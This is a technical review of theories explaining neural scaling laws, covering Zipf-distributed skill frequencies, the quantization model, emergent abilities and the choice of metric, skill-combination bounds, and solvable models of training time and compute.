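Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a power of D with any small exponent. Each training example consists of an item from an endless list, such as a word, and the item's label. Item k turns up with probability p_k. The learner stores every pair in a table, so it answers correctly if it has met the item before and fails if it has not. The expected error on the next example adds up, over all items, the chance that the item comes next and was missing from all D examples:

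L(D) = Σ_k p_k·(1 − p_k)^D

If there are m equally common items, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). If some are rarer than others, the error is roughly the total probability of all items rarer than 1/D, just as the loss after t training steps was roughly the weight of the components with rates below 1/t. Now suppose that the frequencies follow Zipf's law, which makes them fall as a power of the item's rank:

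p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)), with α greater than 0

The item at rank K has a probability of 1/D when K is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The items beyond it have a total probability proportional to K^(−α), and hence

L(D) ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

When α is 1, the error is about 0.89/√D, or 9% after 100 examples and 0.9% after 10,000. When α is 0.1, the error falls with an exponent of only 0.091. Frequencies that fall exponentially with rank give an exponent of 1, as in classical statistics, so small exponents require a long tail of rare items. For learners in general, *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) similarly associates exponential curves with uniform environments and power laws with a heavy tail of rare situations.

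The exponent α/(α+1) has the same form as b/(1+b), the exponent of a kernel trained on noisy answers, but it arises without noise because D draws from a Zipf list include many repeats. They cover only about D^(1/(α+1)) different items, while D examples can teach a kernel D patterns. Noisy labels do not change the exponent, because estimating an answer for each of the K items the learner has met adds an error proportional to K/D, which is also proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). Hutter also found that the error at a single moment of a single run is too random to show a curve, since the learner is either right or wrong. The error averaged over the run so far has the same exponent and varies much less.

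Hutter then tried the theory on the first 20,469 words of a book. The frequency of the kth most common English word is roughly proportional to 1/k, so α is close to 0, where the formula predicts no improvement at all. The learning curve still looked like a power law at moderate D, because the list of words was finite and more than half of them appeared only once. At larger D the error fell faster than the fitted law. So word frequencies alone cannot determine the exponent. Hutter called his learner "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", since it cannot generalize and has no size, but he believed it captured a true reason for the scaling laws in data.

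### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues count skills instead of words. They call an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill a quantum, for example the ability to recall a fact or carry out an algorithm, and make three hypotheses:

1. Many prediction problems break down into quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. Its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. A larger network or dataset only adds more quanta from further down the list.
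3. The frequencies with which predictions call for the quanta follow Zipf's law, p_k = k^(−(α+1))/ζ(α+1), where the zeta function ζ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that each prediction relies on one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has the loss

L_n = a + (b − a)·Σ_(k>n) p_k ≈ a + (b − a)·n^(−α)/(α·ζ(α+1))

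so the reducible loss falls as n^(−α). Other assumptions about the loss before and after learning give the same power law, in one case with a logarithmic correction.

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and α_N = α. If a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, it learns every quantum up to the rank n where D·p_n = τ. Then n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), which gives Hutter's exponent:

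α_D = α/(α+1)

In Hutter's model the threshold τ is 1, and raising it makes the curve less random. Michaud and colleagues derive the same exponent for training steps when a network sees its data only once. They assume that the gradient for a quantum is proportional to its frequency p_k, so the number of steps needed to learn it is proportional to 1/p_k.

If α = 0.4, a network that has learned 100 quanta still lacks the relevant quantum in 13% of predictions, and one that has learned 1,000 lacks it in 5%. The hundredth quantum is relevant to one prediction in about 2,000 and the thousandth to one in about 49,000. If learning a quantum takes τ = 100 relevant examples, the first hundred quanta take about 196,000 examples and the first thousand take 4.9 million. Ten times the parameters and 25 times the data therefore divide the reducible loss by 2.5, so the exponents are 0.4 for parameters and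 0.29 for data. The best amount of data would grow as N^1.4, where N is the number of parameters, faster than the proportional growth that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

The assumption that every quantum takes the same number of parameters has some support for pure memory. In experiments with one-layer and twelve-layer transformers, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that the amount a network can memorize is proportional to its number of parameters, at roughly 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. A 20-bit fact would then take 20 to 40 parameters. A skill such as arithmetic requires computation as well as storage, and this result does not show that all such skills take the same number of parameters.

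### A task with known skills

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built multitask sparse parity, a task whose quanta they knew. Each input has 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is on, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three bits, chosen at random from the last 100, and the network must report whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The frequency of the kth most common subtask is proportional to k^(−1.4), so α is 0.4.

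They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps, with 20,000 fresh examples per step. They also trained one wide network on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The mean loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, steps and data. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, and the mean was smooth because it averaged over many of these drops.

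The exponents matched the theory less well. The predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, but the measured one was 0.45. Michaud and colleagues point out that the time to learn a subtask grew as p_k^(−0.81) instead of 1/p_k, but by their formula this raises the exponent only to 0.4/(1.4 × 0.81), or 0.35. The finite list of subtasks may explain part of the remaining gap. With 500 subtasks, the loss left after the first 100 are learned is less than half of what it would be with infinitely many, so the loss curve should steepen as a network nears the end of the list.

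The exponent for data was also well above the prediction when α was small. In those runs the researchers had recorded the loss at its lowest point, before the network had learned all the subtasks it could. When they also counted the subtasks learned later, the total grew approximately as D^(1/(α+1)), as predicted. The exponent for parameters was below α for small α and above it for large α. The task satisfies the first and third hypotheses by construction, so the experiment could test only the order of learning and the assumptions about parameters, data and time.

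### Looking for quanta in language models

Nobody has a list of the quanta of real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the Pythia models' loss on each of about 10 million tokens. The losses did not bunch around two values, as they would if every prediction relied on a single skill that a network either has or lacks. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, or about 3.5 to 7 nats.

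The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these predictions draw on many quanta, as some biological traits depend on many genes. The results could then still fit the hypothesis, but it becomes harder to test, because many small jumps look much like smooth improvement. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops may be noise, since they had only one training run for each size.

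They also tried to find the quanta directly. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how each parameter affects that prediction, so two tokens with similar gradients probably depend on the same part of the network. The researchers chose 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, leaving out tokens that it could copy from a phrase earlier in the text. They then grouped the chosen tokens by the angles between their gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model had to continue a sequence of numbers.

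If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow a power law in rank, with a slope on log-log axes set by the scaling exponent. The measured α_N of 0.083 implies a slope of −1.08, and the observed slope between ranks 100 and 1,000 was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of the slope at 0.2 or more, so the two are compatible. But when they applied the method to a parity network with a known slope of −1.4, they got about −1.1, an error of 0.3.

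Even an error of 0.2 in either direction allows any α_N from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss takes 33 million times as many parameters if α_N is 0.04, and five times as many if it is 0.44. The expected slope is also doubtful, because it comes from a fit without a floor. The refitted Chinchilla exponent would put it at −1.35, which is also within 0.2 of the measurement. The groups contain only tokens that the smallest model had already mastered, whereas the improvement from scaling comes from the quanta it had not yet learned.

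### The link between parameters and data

Eliminating α from the two exponents gives a prediction without free constants, α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N). The table compares it with published fits.

| Training runs | α_N | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Pythia, no floor, training steps in place of data | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037–0.06 |
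| Chinchilla runs, original fit | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Chinchilla runs, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues compared the formula with exponents from many studies. In one set of experiments, α_D was mostly below α_N, as the formula requires, and the original Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to the formula than to equality. They judged the evidence too messy to support or contradict their model. The refit later moved the Chinchilla exponents away from the formula. The new α_D is about five standard errors above the prediction and within one standard error of α_N. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate data exponent at each network size, and all of these are also above the prediction.

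The model's assumption that the two resources set separate limits may also be wrong. In the theory, the scarcer resource sets n, and adding more of the other has no effect. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, larger networks learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to models trained repeatedly on the same text, where further passes add no new rare skills. It replaces the abrupt switch between the two limits with a smooth interpolation, a practical choice that does not follow from the hypotheses.

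*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the theory for treating quanta as independent skills whose contributions add up, and for relying on groups that researchers identify only after training and often cannot interpret. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports, from checkpoints of language models, that the models learn component tasks before the composite tasks built from them. If a common skill depends on a rare one, frequency alone cannot determine the order of learning.

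### Stored associations and random barriers

An associative memory, an older idea, is an explicit model of how weights can store facts. It represents each question k by a list of w numbers, x_k, and its answer by another list, y_k, and adds up the products y_k·x_kᵀ to form one table of weights. Multiplying the table by x_k returns y_k plus interference from every other question whose list overlaps with x_k. At most w lists can avoid overlapping. If the memory stores the w most frequent facts exactly, and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, the remaining loss falls as w^(−α). The table has w² entries, so the exponent for parameters is α/2, half that of the quantization model, unless the memory stores more facts and tolerates some interference.

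*The AI Hippocampus* (2026) reports that Cabannes and colleagues used a simple transformer-based model in 2024 to study how the error of such a memory depends on its size and the amount of data. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) credits them with proving that one term in a transformer's memory capacity is proportional to w. In its own experiments, memorization grew in proportion to the number of attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, and to the square of each head's dimension. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) used the same kind of memory to study an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into training steps.

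Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, derived a power law without assuming one for the skills. In this theory, training is a series of jumps from one internal algorithm to a better one, each across a barrier of random height. The waiting time before a jump grows exponentially with the barrier's height, and high barriers are exponentially rare, so the waiting times follow a power law. Making n jumps then takes a time proportional to n^(1/μ), where μ is a constant below 1. If the loss is inversely proportional to n, it falls as training time to the power −μ. The exponent for data is also μ, so data and time share an exponent, as in the quantization model. But the exponent for parameters contains additional constants, so the theory can fit almost any pair of α_N and α_D.

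### Optimizers and the order of learning

Learning time should be proportional to 1/p_k under plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the gradient. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and so speeds up the learning of rare skills. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network began to improve rapidly on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the more common one. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long that 1/p_k would predict.

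They explain the effect with sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Until the network has learned the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines nearly all the directions. That gradient then vanishes and the next skill's gradient determines the directions, with steps just as large. If every skill takes the same time, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of steps, and the exponent for steps is α instead of α/(α+1).

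This domino model gives equal exponents for parameters and steps, close to the refitted Chinchilla values. Liu and colleagues do not claim that it fully describes scaling. Networks learn skills in a strict order only if each skill is much rarer than the one before, but under Zipf's law the hundredth and hundred-and-first skills are almost equally common. Liu and colleagues also trained networks on multitask sparse parity with four settings of Adam, and the exponents changed with the setting. The best-performing settings mostly gave exponents between α/(α+1) and α.

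In Liu and colleagues' geometry model, skills share parameters. Each skill corresponds to a direction in the space of all parameters, and the network's level of skill is the distance it has moved in that direction. When there are more skills than parameters, the directions overlap, so progress on one skill can undo progress on another. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 skills, with the frequency of the kth skill proportional to 1/k (α = 0). The quantization and domino models predict no improvement in this case, but the loss fell with an exponent of 0.34, close to the Chinchilla value.

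That match may depend on the length of the list. Frequencies of 1/k have an infinite sum over an endless list, so the list must be finite. Even without overlaps, a learner that masters 1,000 such skills in order halves its remaining loss between the tenth skill and the hundredth, giving an exponent of 0.30. With a million skills, the exponent over the same stretch is 0.10.

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out what frequencies of 1/k do to training time. Their model predicts the next token from the current one alone, using a table of V × V weights, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Under gradient descent on the squared error, each row of the table learns at a rate proportional to the frequency of its token. For large V, the share of the reducible loss left after t steps is about

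1 − ln(2t)/ln V

Each tenfold increase in steps removes the same amount of loss, not the same fraction, so the loss does not follow a power law. With a vocabulary of V = 32,000 tokens, the formula gives about 5,700 steps to remove 90% of the reducible loss. Sign descent needs a number of steps proportional to √V, roughly 200 here. Kunstner and Bach checked both formulas on pairs of tokens from a collection of web pages. The loss curves came close to the predictions, and the growth with V matched after they fitted one constant for each method.

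For frequencies that fall faster than 1/k, their analysis of gradient descent gives a power law in steps with exponent α/(α+1), the same exponent as in the quantization model. Sign descent loses its advantage for these frequencies because its training time still grows with V, while gradient descent's does not. These results are for the training error of a linear model that processes all its data at every step. Within this family of theories, then, the loss can follow a lasting power law only if skill frequencies fall more steeply than word frequencies, and the gradient groups are too imprecise to show whether they do.

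## Why smooth loss can hide abrupt abilities, 2022 to 2025

A language model's average loss falls smoothly with scale, but its score on a particular task may stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rise quickly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The table gives the scale at which five of these abilities first appeared.

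| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefiting from written intermediate steps in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning in mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Answering exam questions on 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 |
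| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These thresholds are specific to model families, and better training data might lower them. A model's failure at one scale is also weak evidence that a larger model will fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the last task in the table, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had proposed, apparently because it was larger.

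### The choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attribute the jumps to how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The expected exact-match score, which counts only perfect answers, is p^30. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the expected share of correct tokens rises by the same amount, but the expected exact-match score rises from 0.04 to 0.74.

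"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) rescored the same model outputs with metrics that give partial credit. Scoring arithmetic answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them turned the jump into a gradual improvement. Larger test sets also smoothed the curves. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on a set of 100 questions nine times out of ten, so a small test can make a weak ability look absent. The paper also produced new jumps in several kinds of image network just by choosing a harsh metric.

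Wei and colleagues had already measured the cross-entropy loss on six tasks with sudden jumps, and it improved even at model sizes where the scores were flat. But they thought the metric could not fully explain the jumps, because scores also jump on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a threshold can produce a jump there too. If the model's internal score for the right answer grows smoothly with scale, and the model answers correctly once that score passes a threshold, its accuracy on the question jumps from 0 to 1. Accuracy on a whole test jumps this way only if most of its questions have similar thresholds.

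The steepness of the jumps is also hard to explain by the metric alone. If only one answer is right, the loss per answer token is ℓ = −ln p, and the exact-match score for a 30-token answer is e^(−30ℓ). Raising the score from 0.04 to 0.74 requires ℓ to fall by a factor of 10.5. If ℓ fell with compute at the exponent of 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla data, this would take about 540,000 times the compute, far more than in the jumps that Wei and colleagues plotted. A sharp jump in exact match therefore requires the loss on the answer tokens to fall much faster than the average loss, which the metric does not explain.

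### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the metric explanation on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam, using checkpoints from during training. Besides accuracy, it used two smooth measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the model's probabilities for all the options. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 1/4 has a Brier score of 0.75, and a perfect model has a score of 0. Under all three measures, performance improved markedly only once the pre-training loss had dropped below a certain value.

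An exam on many subjects tests many facts, so a shared threshold is surprising if the model learns those facts one at a time. The threshold might come from a skill that every question needs, such as matching an answer to its letter, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trains models on addition and tests them on longer numbers. Instead of exact match, it measures the largest loss on any single token of the answer. This measure changes smoothly whenever the token losses do, yet it reflects whether the whole answer is right. Across training runs that differed only in their random seed, the results still fell into two clusters, one for runs that acquired the ability and one for runs that did not.

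*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use. One badly chosen metric could not produce all of these jumps. But the experiments used small models, so they do not show how often abilities appear this way in large ones.

### One skill or many

The quantization model, in which a network learns indivisible skills in order of their frequency, can explain why the average loss falls smoothly even when abilities appear abruptly. If the network has learned n skills and their frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent α + 1, learning one more reduces the remaining reducible loss by a fraction of about α/n. For α = 0.4, the thousandth skill lowers it by 0.04%. This change is too small to see on a loss curve, but on a test where every question depends on that skill,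 the network would go from failing to succeeding.

Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on a single quantum, or discrete skill, and polygenic if several quanta contribute. Most tokens in the Pythia models looked polygenic, because their loss improved at several model sizes. Labeling tokens this way assumes that discrete skills exist, so the labels cannot be evidence that they do.

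Whole tasks can also improve abruptly or gradually, depending on which quanta they need. If the number of quanta a network learns is proportional to its size N, a task that depends on the quanta ranked 1,000 to 1,100 goes from failure to success while N grows by 10%. A task that depends equally on the quanta ranked 100, 1,000 and 10,000 improves in three steps, each at ten times the network size of the one before. Michaud and colleagues use this to explain why some tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, improve steadily while others improve abruptly.

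One suggested test of whether the sharp drops in the Pythia curves were only noise is to train several runs at each size and see whether the mean loss falls smoothly. But the addition experiments show that a smooth mean would not prove this. If a larger network is only more likely to learn the skill, the mean over many runs will improve gradually even though each run either succeeds or fails. The spread of results across runs is more informative.

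### Combinations of skills

Most tasks need several skills at once. If a model applies each of four skills correctly 80% of the time and the failures are independent, it applies all four correctly only 41% of the time. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that competence in combinations nevertheless follows soon after competence in the separate skills. They take the scaling law for the loss as given and do not model training. Their other main assumptions are:

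1. Text consists of pieces, each of which requires m skills to understand. These skills are a random draw from a long list, though there are far fewer skills than pieces.
2. Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a piece, and the average loss on them closely tracks the model's reducible loss on ordinary text.

For example, in the sentence "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives the two groups equal probability has a loss of 0.69 on that choice, all of it reducible. Gaps in understanding therefore add to the reducible loss, even when that loss is a small part of the total.

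The proof first uses the loss to limit the share of pieces that fail. If the average question loss per piece is δ and a piece counts as failed when its loss is at least 1/2, then at most a share f = 2δ of the pieces fail. The failed pieces are unknown and might all depend on the same few skills, so Arora and Goyal bound the damage to skills for every possible set of failures.

With M pieces, there are about 2^(H(f)·M) possible sets of failed pieces, where H(f) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability f. Take one of these sets and any group that contains a share u of the skills. The failed pieces use m·f·M skills between them, counting repeats. A random draw would take a share u of these from the group. The probability that it takes g times as many is about 2^(−m·f·M·κ), where κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between coins that land heads with probabilities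 gu and u. So if

H(f) < m·f·κ

the expected number of sets with such a concentration goes to zero as M grows. At least a share 1 − u of the skills then have an error rate of at most g·f, wherever the failures occur.

If 10% of pieces of text fail and each piece needs eight skills, the inequality guarantees that at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of 31% or less. With 16 skills per piece, the limit falls to 24%. The guarantee is better for more complex text because each failed piece involves more skills, so the failures cannot concentrate on a few of them.

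The argument extends to combinations of skills by joining every j pieces into one longer piece. Each long piece contains j·m random skills, or m random groups of j skills, and at most a share j·f of the long pieces fail. If scaling has meanwhile divided the loss by j, this limit is back at f, and the same inequality then applies to groups of j skills. Without the lower loss, a group could fail up to about j times as often as a single skill.

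If a tenfold increase in parameters and data halves the reducible loss, a model competent in single skills becomes equally competent in pairs of skills after one such increase, in groups of four after two and in groups of eight after three. In one example, a model masters 10,000 individual skills after 10^10 tokens and is competent in most groups of eight after 10^13. There are about 10^32 such groups, so the model cannot have seen most of them in training.

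This result is more about generalization than suddenness. The guaranteed error rates improve gradually, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Each tenfold increase in both resources also takes 100 times the compute. The conclusion depends heavily on skills being mixed at random, which prevents errors from concentrating on a particular combination. The theory allows for separate clusters of text, such as newspapers and mathematics, but it cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each cluster.

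### Models with exact learning times

Neither of these theories derives the moment at which a network learns a skill. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, do so for multitask sparse parity, the artificial task in which the skills and their frequencies are known. Their learner has the skills built in and has to learn only how strongly to use each one. The strength R_k of skill k is the product of two parameters, like a connection through two layers, and its target value is S. If the two parameters start equal, gradient descent on the squared error gives

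dR_k/dt = 2η·p_k·R_k·(S − R_k)

where p_k is the skill's frequency and η the step size. The factor R_k appears because the gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other one. When both are small, learning is slow, and progress in one speeds up the other. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

R_k/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1)·e^(−2η·p_k·S·t))

If a skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength, it goes from 10% to 90% while the training time roughly doubles. With one layer, the gap to the target would shrink exponentially from the start, and the skill would reach 90% only at 22 times the training time it needed to reach 10%. Every skill follows the same curve, stretched in time in proportion to 1/p_k. Adding up the losses of many skills gives the same exponents as the quantization model for parameters, data and time. For compute, the exponent is α/(α + 2).

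Nam and colleagues tested the model on ordinary two-layer networks, which have to discover the skills that are built into the model. They trained a network on one skill and found that it learned 22 times more slowly than the model. With that single correction, the formula predicted when a network would learn each of five skills, including the rarest, which it predicted would take 13 times as long as the most common. A similar calibration worked for data, with about 800 examples per skill, and for size, with about four neurons per skill. A transformer's learning times also followed the predicted power of the skill's rank.

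The fit was not perfect. The networks took longer to finish learning a skill than the formula predicted, and they improved more abruptly as data increased. In networks with few neurons, a rarer skill sometimes displaced a more common one, so the results varied considerably between runs.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a model without built-in skills. A student network learns from a teacher whose output is a weighted sum of many neurons, each responding to its own direction in the input. The k-th teacher neuron has a weight proportional to k^(−β), with β greater than 1/2. The activation function gives a student neuron almost no gradient until the neuron points roughly in the right direction.

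Let o be the squared cosine of the angle between a student neuron and a teacher neuron with weight c. In the simplest case, as long as o is small,

do/dt ≈ 8c·o², and therefore o(t) ≈ 1 / (1/o(0) − 8c·t)

The denominator reaches zero at t* = 1/(8c·o(0)), which is roughly when the student learns the direction. With 2,048 input coordinates, o typically starts near 1/2,048, and it is still about 0.5% at 90% of t* and about 5% at 99%. The loss therefore stays nearly flat until close to t*, then drops by an amount proportional to c².

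The k-th drop therefore comes at a time proportional to k^β and has a size proportional to k^(−2β). The drops still to come add up to roughly k^(−(2β−1)), so in terms of time

L ∝ t^(−(2β−1)/β)

A student can learn only about as many directions as it has neurons, which gives an exponent of 2β − 1 for width. For β = 0.8, the exponents are 0.75 for time, 0.6 for width and 1/3 for compute. In simulations with 1,024 teacher neurons, the slope for compute was slightly steeper than 1/3, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the finite number of teacher neurons.

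The difficult part of the proof is that any student neuron could move toward any teacher neuron. Ren and colleagues show that the student neurons barely affect one another while they are small, and that once one of them matches a teacher direction, the error in that direction vanishes and no longer attracts the others. The order in which the student learns the directions depends on each direction's teacher weight multiplied by the starting overlap o(0), which is random. Chance can therefore affect when a run learns a particular direction without changing the power law of the total loss.

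The choice of step size also affects the exponent. Weak directions need smaller steps because noise from individual examples would otherwise overwhelm their gradients. If the researcher chooses the best step size for each amount of data, the exponent for data is (2β − 1)/(2β), or 0.375 for β = 0.8. This is half the exponent for time at a fixed step size. We therefore can't infer β from a loss curve without knowing how the step size changed.

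### Forecasting an ability from the loss

In all the models with discrete skills, the average loss can show at most how many skills a network has learned, not which ones. Forecasting a particular ability requires more information, and the accounts differ on what is needed.

| Account | Information needed besides the average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Choice of metric | How the probability of each answer token changes with scale |
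| Threshold in pre-training loss | The threshold, which we learn from a model that has crossed it |
| Michaud and colleagues | How often the skill helps to predict training text, and how many examples it takes to learn |
| Arora and Goyal | Competence in the single skills at a smaller scale |
| Nam and colleagues | The learning time of one skill and the relative frequencies of the others |
| Ren and colleagues | The weight of the component and its starting overlap with the network |

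Nam and colleagues came closest to a real forecast, but they knew the list of skills and their frequencies in advance, which no one does for language. Wei and colleagues could not predict the scale at which the score would jump, even from a smoothly improving loss on the task itself. A smooth metric also helps only if we know which one to use, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that researchers may identify it only after the ability has appeared. It adds that users often care about the harsh measure, such as whether a program works.

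Looking inside the network may give earlier warning. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), intervening on a small set of attention heads in pretrained language models brought out abilities before they would have arisen naturally. These abilities depend on a few components of the network, as the single-skill account would suggest, but without intervention they arose abruptly and randomly while the loss fell smoothly. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers cannot yet tell which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

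## Solvable models of training time, compute and learned features, 2024 to 2025

Kernel theory describes the best possible fit to D examples, which a network reaches only after unlimited training. Large language models stop training long before that. They are trained on most of their text only once, so each training step uses a fresh batch, and the number of steps t is the number of tokens D divided by the batch size. Data and compute therefore both grow with the number of steps, with compute C proportional to N·t, where N is the number of parameters. A larger compute budget can go to more parameters or more steps, and finding the best split requires a theory of how the loss falls during training.

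### Fixed features and training time

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) adds gradient descent to the random-feature model. A teacher generates the answers from an infinite list of patterns, and a student learns one weight for each of N random mixtures of those patterns. As in the kernel theories, pattern i has an eigenvalue proportional to i^(−(1+a)) and carries a share of the answer's variance proportional to i^(−(1+b)). The exponent a describes the inputs, and b describes the task, with a larger b meaning an easier task.

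Gradient descent learns the strong patterns first. The error in pattern i shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so learning it takes a time proportional to i^(1+a). After t steps, the student has learned about the first t^(1/(1+a)) patterns. The patterns beyond rank k carry a share of the variance proportional to k^(−b), which gives

L ∝ t^(−b/(1+a))

This is again a sum of exponentials that adds up to a power law, and here the spectrum supplies the decay rates.

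As training continues, the loss levels off at a value limited by the number of parameters N or the amount of data D, with the same limits as in the kernel theories. This value is proportional to N^(−b) or D^(−b), so the exponents for parameters and data are both b. The exponent for time is smaller, α_t = b/(1+a). Simulations with a = 0.25 and b = 0.5 confirmed the predicted exponents of 0.4 for time and 0.5 for parameters and data.

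The best use of compute follows from these limits. A network needs about as many parameters as it has time to learn patterns, so N should grow as t^(1/(1+a)). Since C is proportional to N·t,

N ∝ C^(1/(2+a)), t ∝ C^((1+a)/(2+a)) and L ∝ C^(−b/(2+a))

With the values from the simulations, halving the loss takes 4 times the parameters and 5.7 times the steps, or 23 times the compute.

Both variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling can appear in a single training run. Early in training, a finite network's loss exceeds that of an infinitely wide one by an amount proportional to 1/N, because its random features add noise. Late in training, the excess falls only as N^(−b), because the network lacks some patterns. Averaging several networks removes the noise but doesn't add the missing patterns, so one larger network does better than several small ones for the same total compute.

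The advantage of size also depends on fresh data. When Bordelon and colleagues trained transformers on Wikipedia text, wider networks always had a lower loss during the first pass through the 100 million tokens. When trained repeatedly on a subset of 5 million tokens, wider networks could overfit and do worse.

They consider steps growing faster than parameters to be consistent with the slightly unequal exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues had published for language. The corrected Chinchilla fit weakens this support because its exponents are about equal, whereas with fixed features and one pass through the data, α_D equals α_t and must be smaller than α_N. Equal α_D and α_N would require a ≈ 0, which means eigenvalues that fall barely faster than 1/i.

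A test on images exposed a larger problem, which was that the model underestimated how fast networks improve when they learn features. Bordelon and colleagues trained a residual network to sort the pictures of CIFAR-5M, a much larger set in the style of CIFAR-10, into living and non-living things. From the network's kernel at the start of training they measured a = 1 and b = 0.15, which gives a compute exponent α_C of 0.05. With that exponent, halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Linearized versions of the network, whose features cannot change, followed this prediction closely, but ordinary networks improved much faster.

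### One pass through noisy data

In classical statistics, estimating the parameters from noisy data adds a cost of about N/D, which measured scaling laws do not show. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, explain why this cost can disappear. Their student also sees N random mixtures of the input patterns, the answers contain noise, and a random teacher makes b equal to a. The student sees each example once, and its steps shrink as training proceeds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the loss is

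L ≈ E + A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−a/(1+a))

(Lin and colleagues write a for the whole decay exponent of the spectrum, 1 + a here, so in their notation the two powers are a − 1 and (a − 1)/a.)

One pass through D examples teaches the student only about D^(1/(1+a)) patterns, and it pays the cost of noise only for those. The cost is therefore about

min(N, D^(1/(1+a))) / D

and adding parameters beyond D^(1/(1+a)) does not increase it. It is never of a larger order than the other two terms, so it leaves the exponents unchanged. If a = 0.5, a million examples teach about 10,000 patterns, and the cost is about 0.01. A fit that estimated a million parameters separately would have a cost of about 1.

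For a spectrum that falls as i^(−1.5), which is a = 0.5 here and a = 1.5 in their notation, the exponents are

α_N = 0.5

α_D = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3

α_C = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = (1/6)/(5/6) = 0.2

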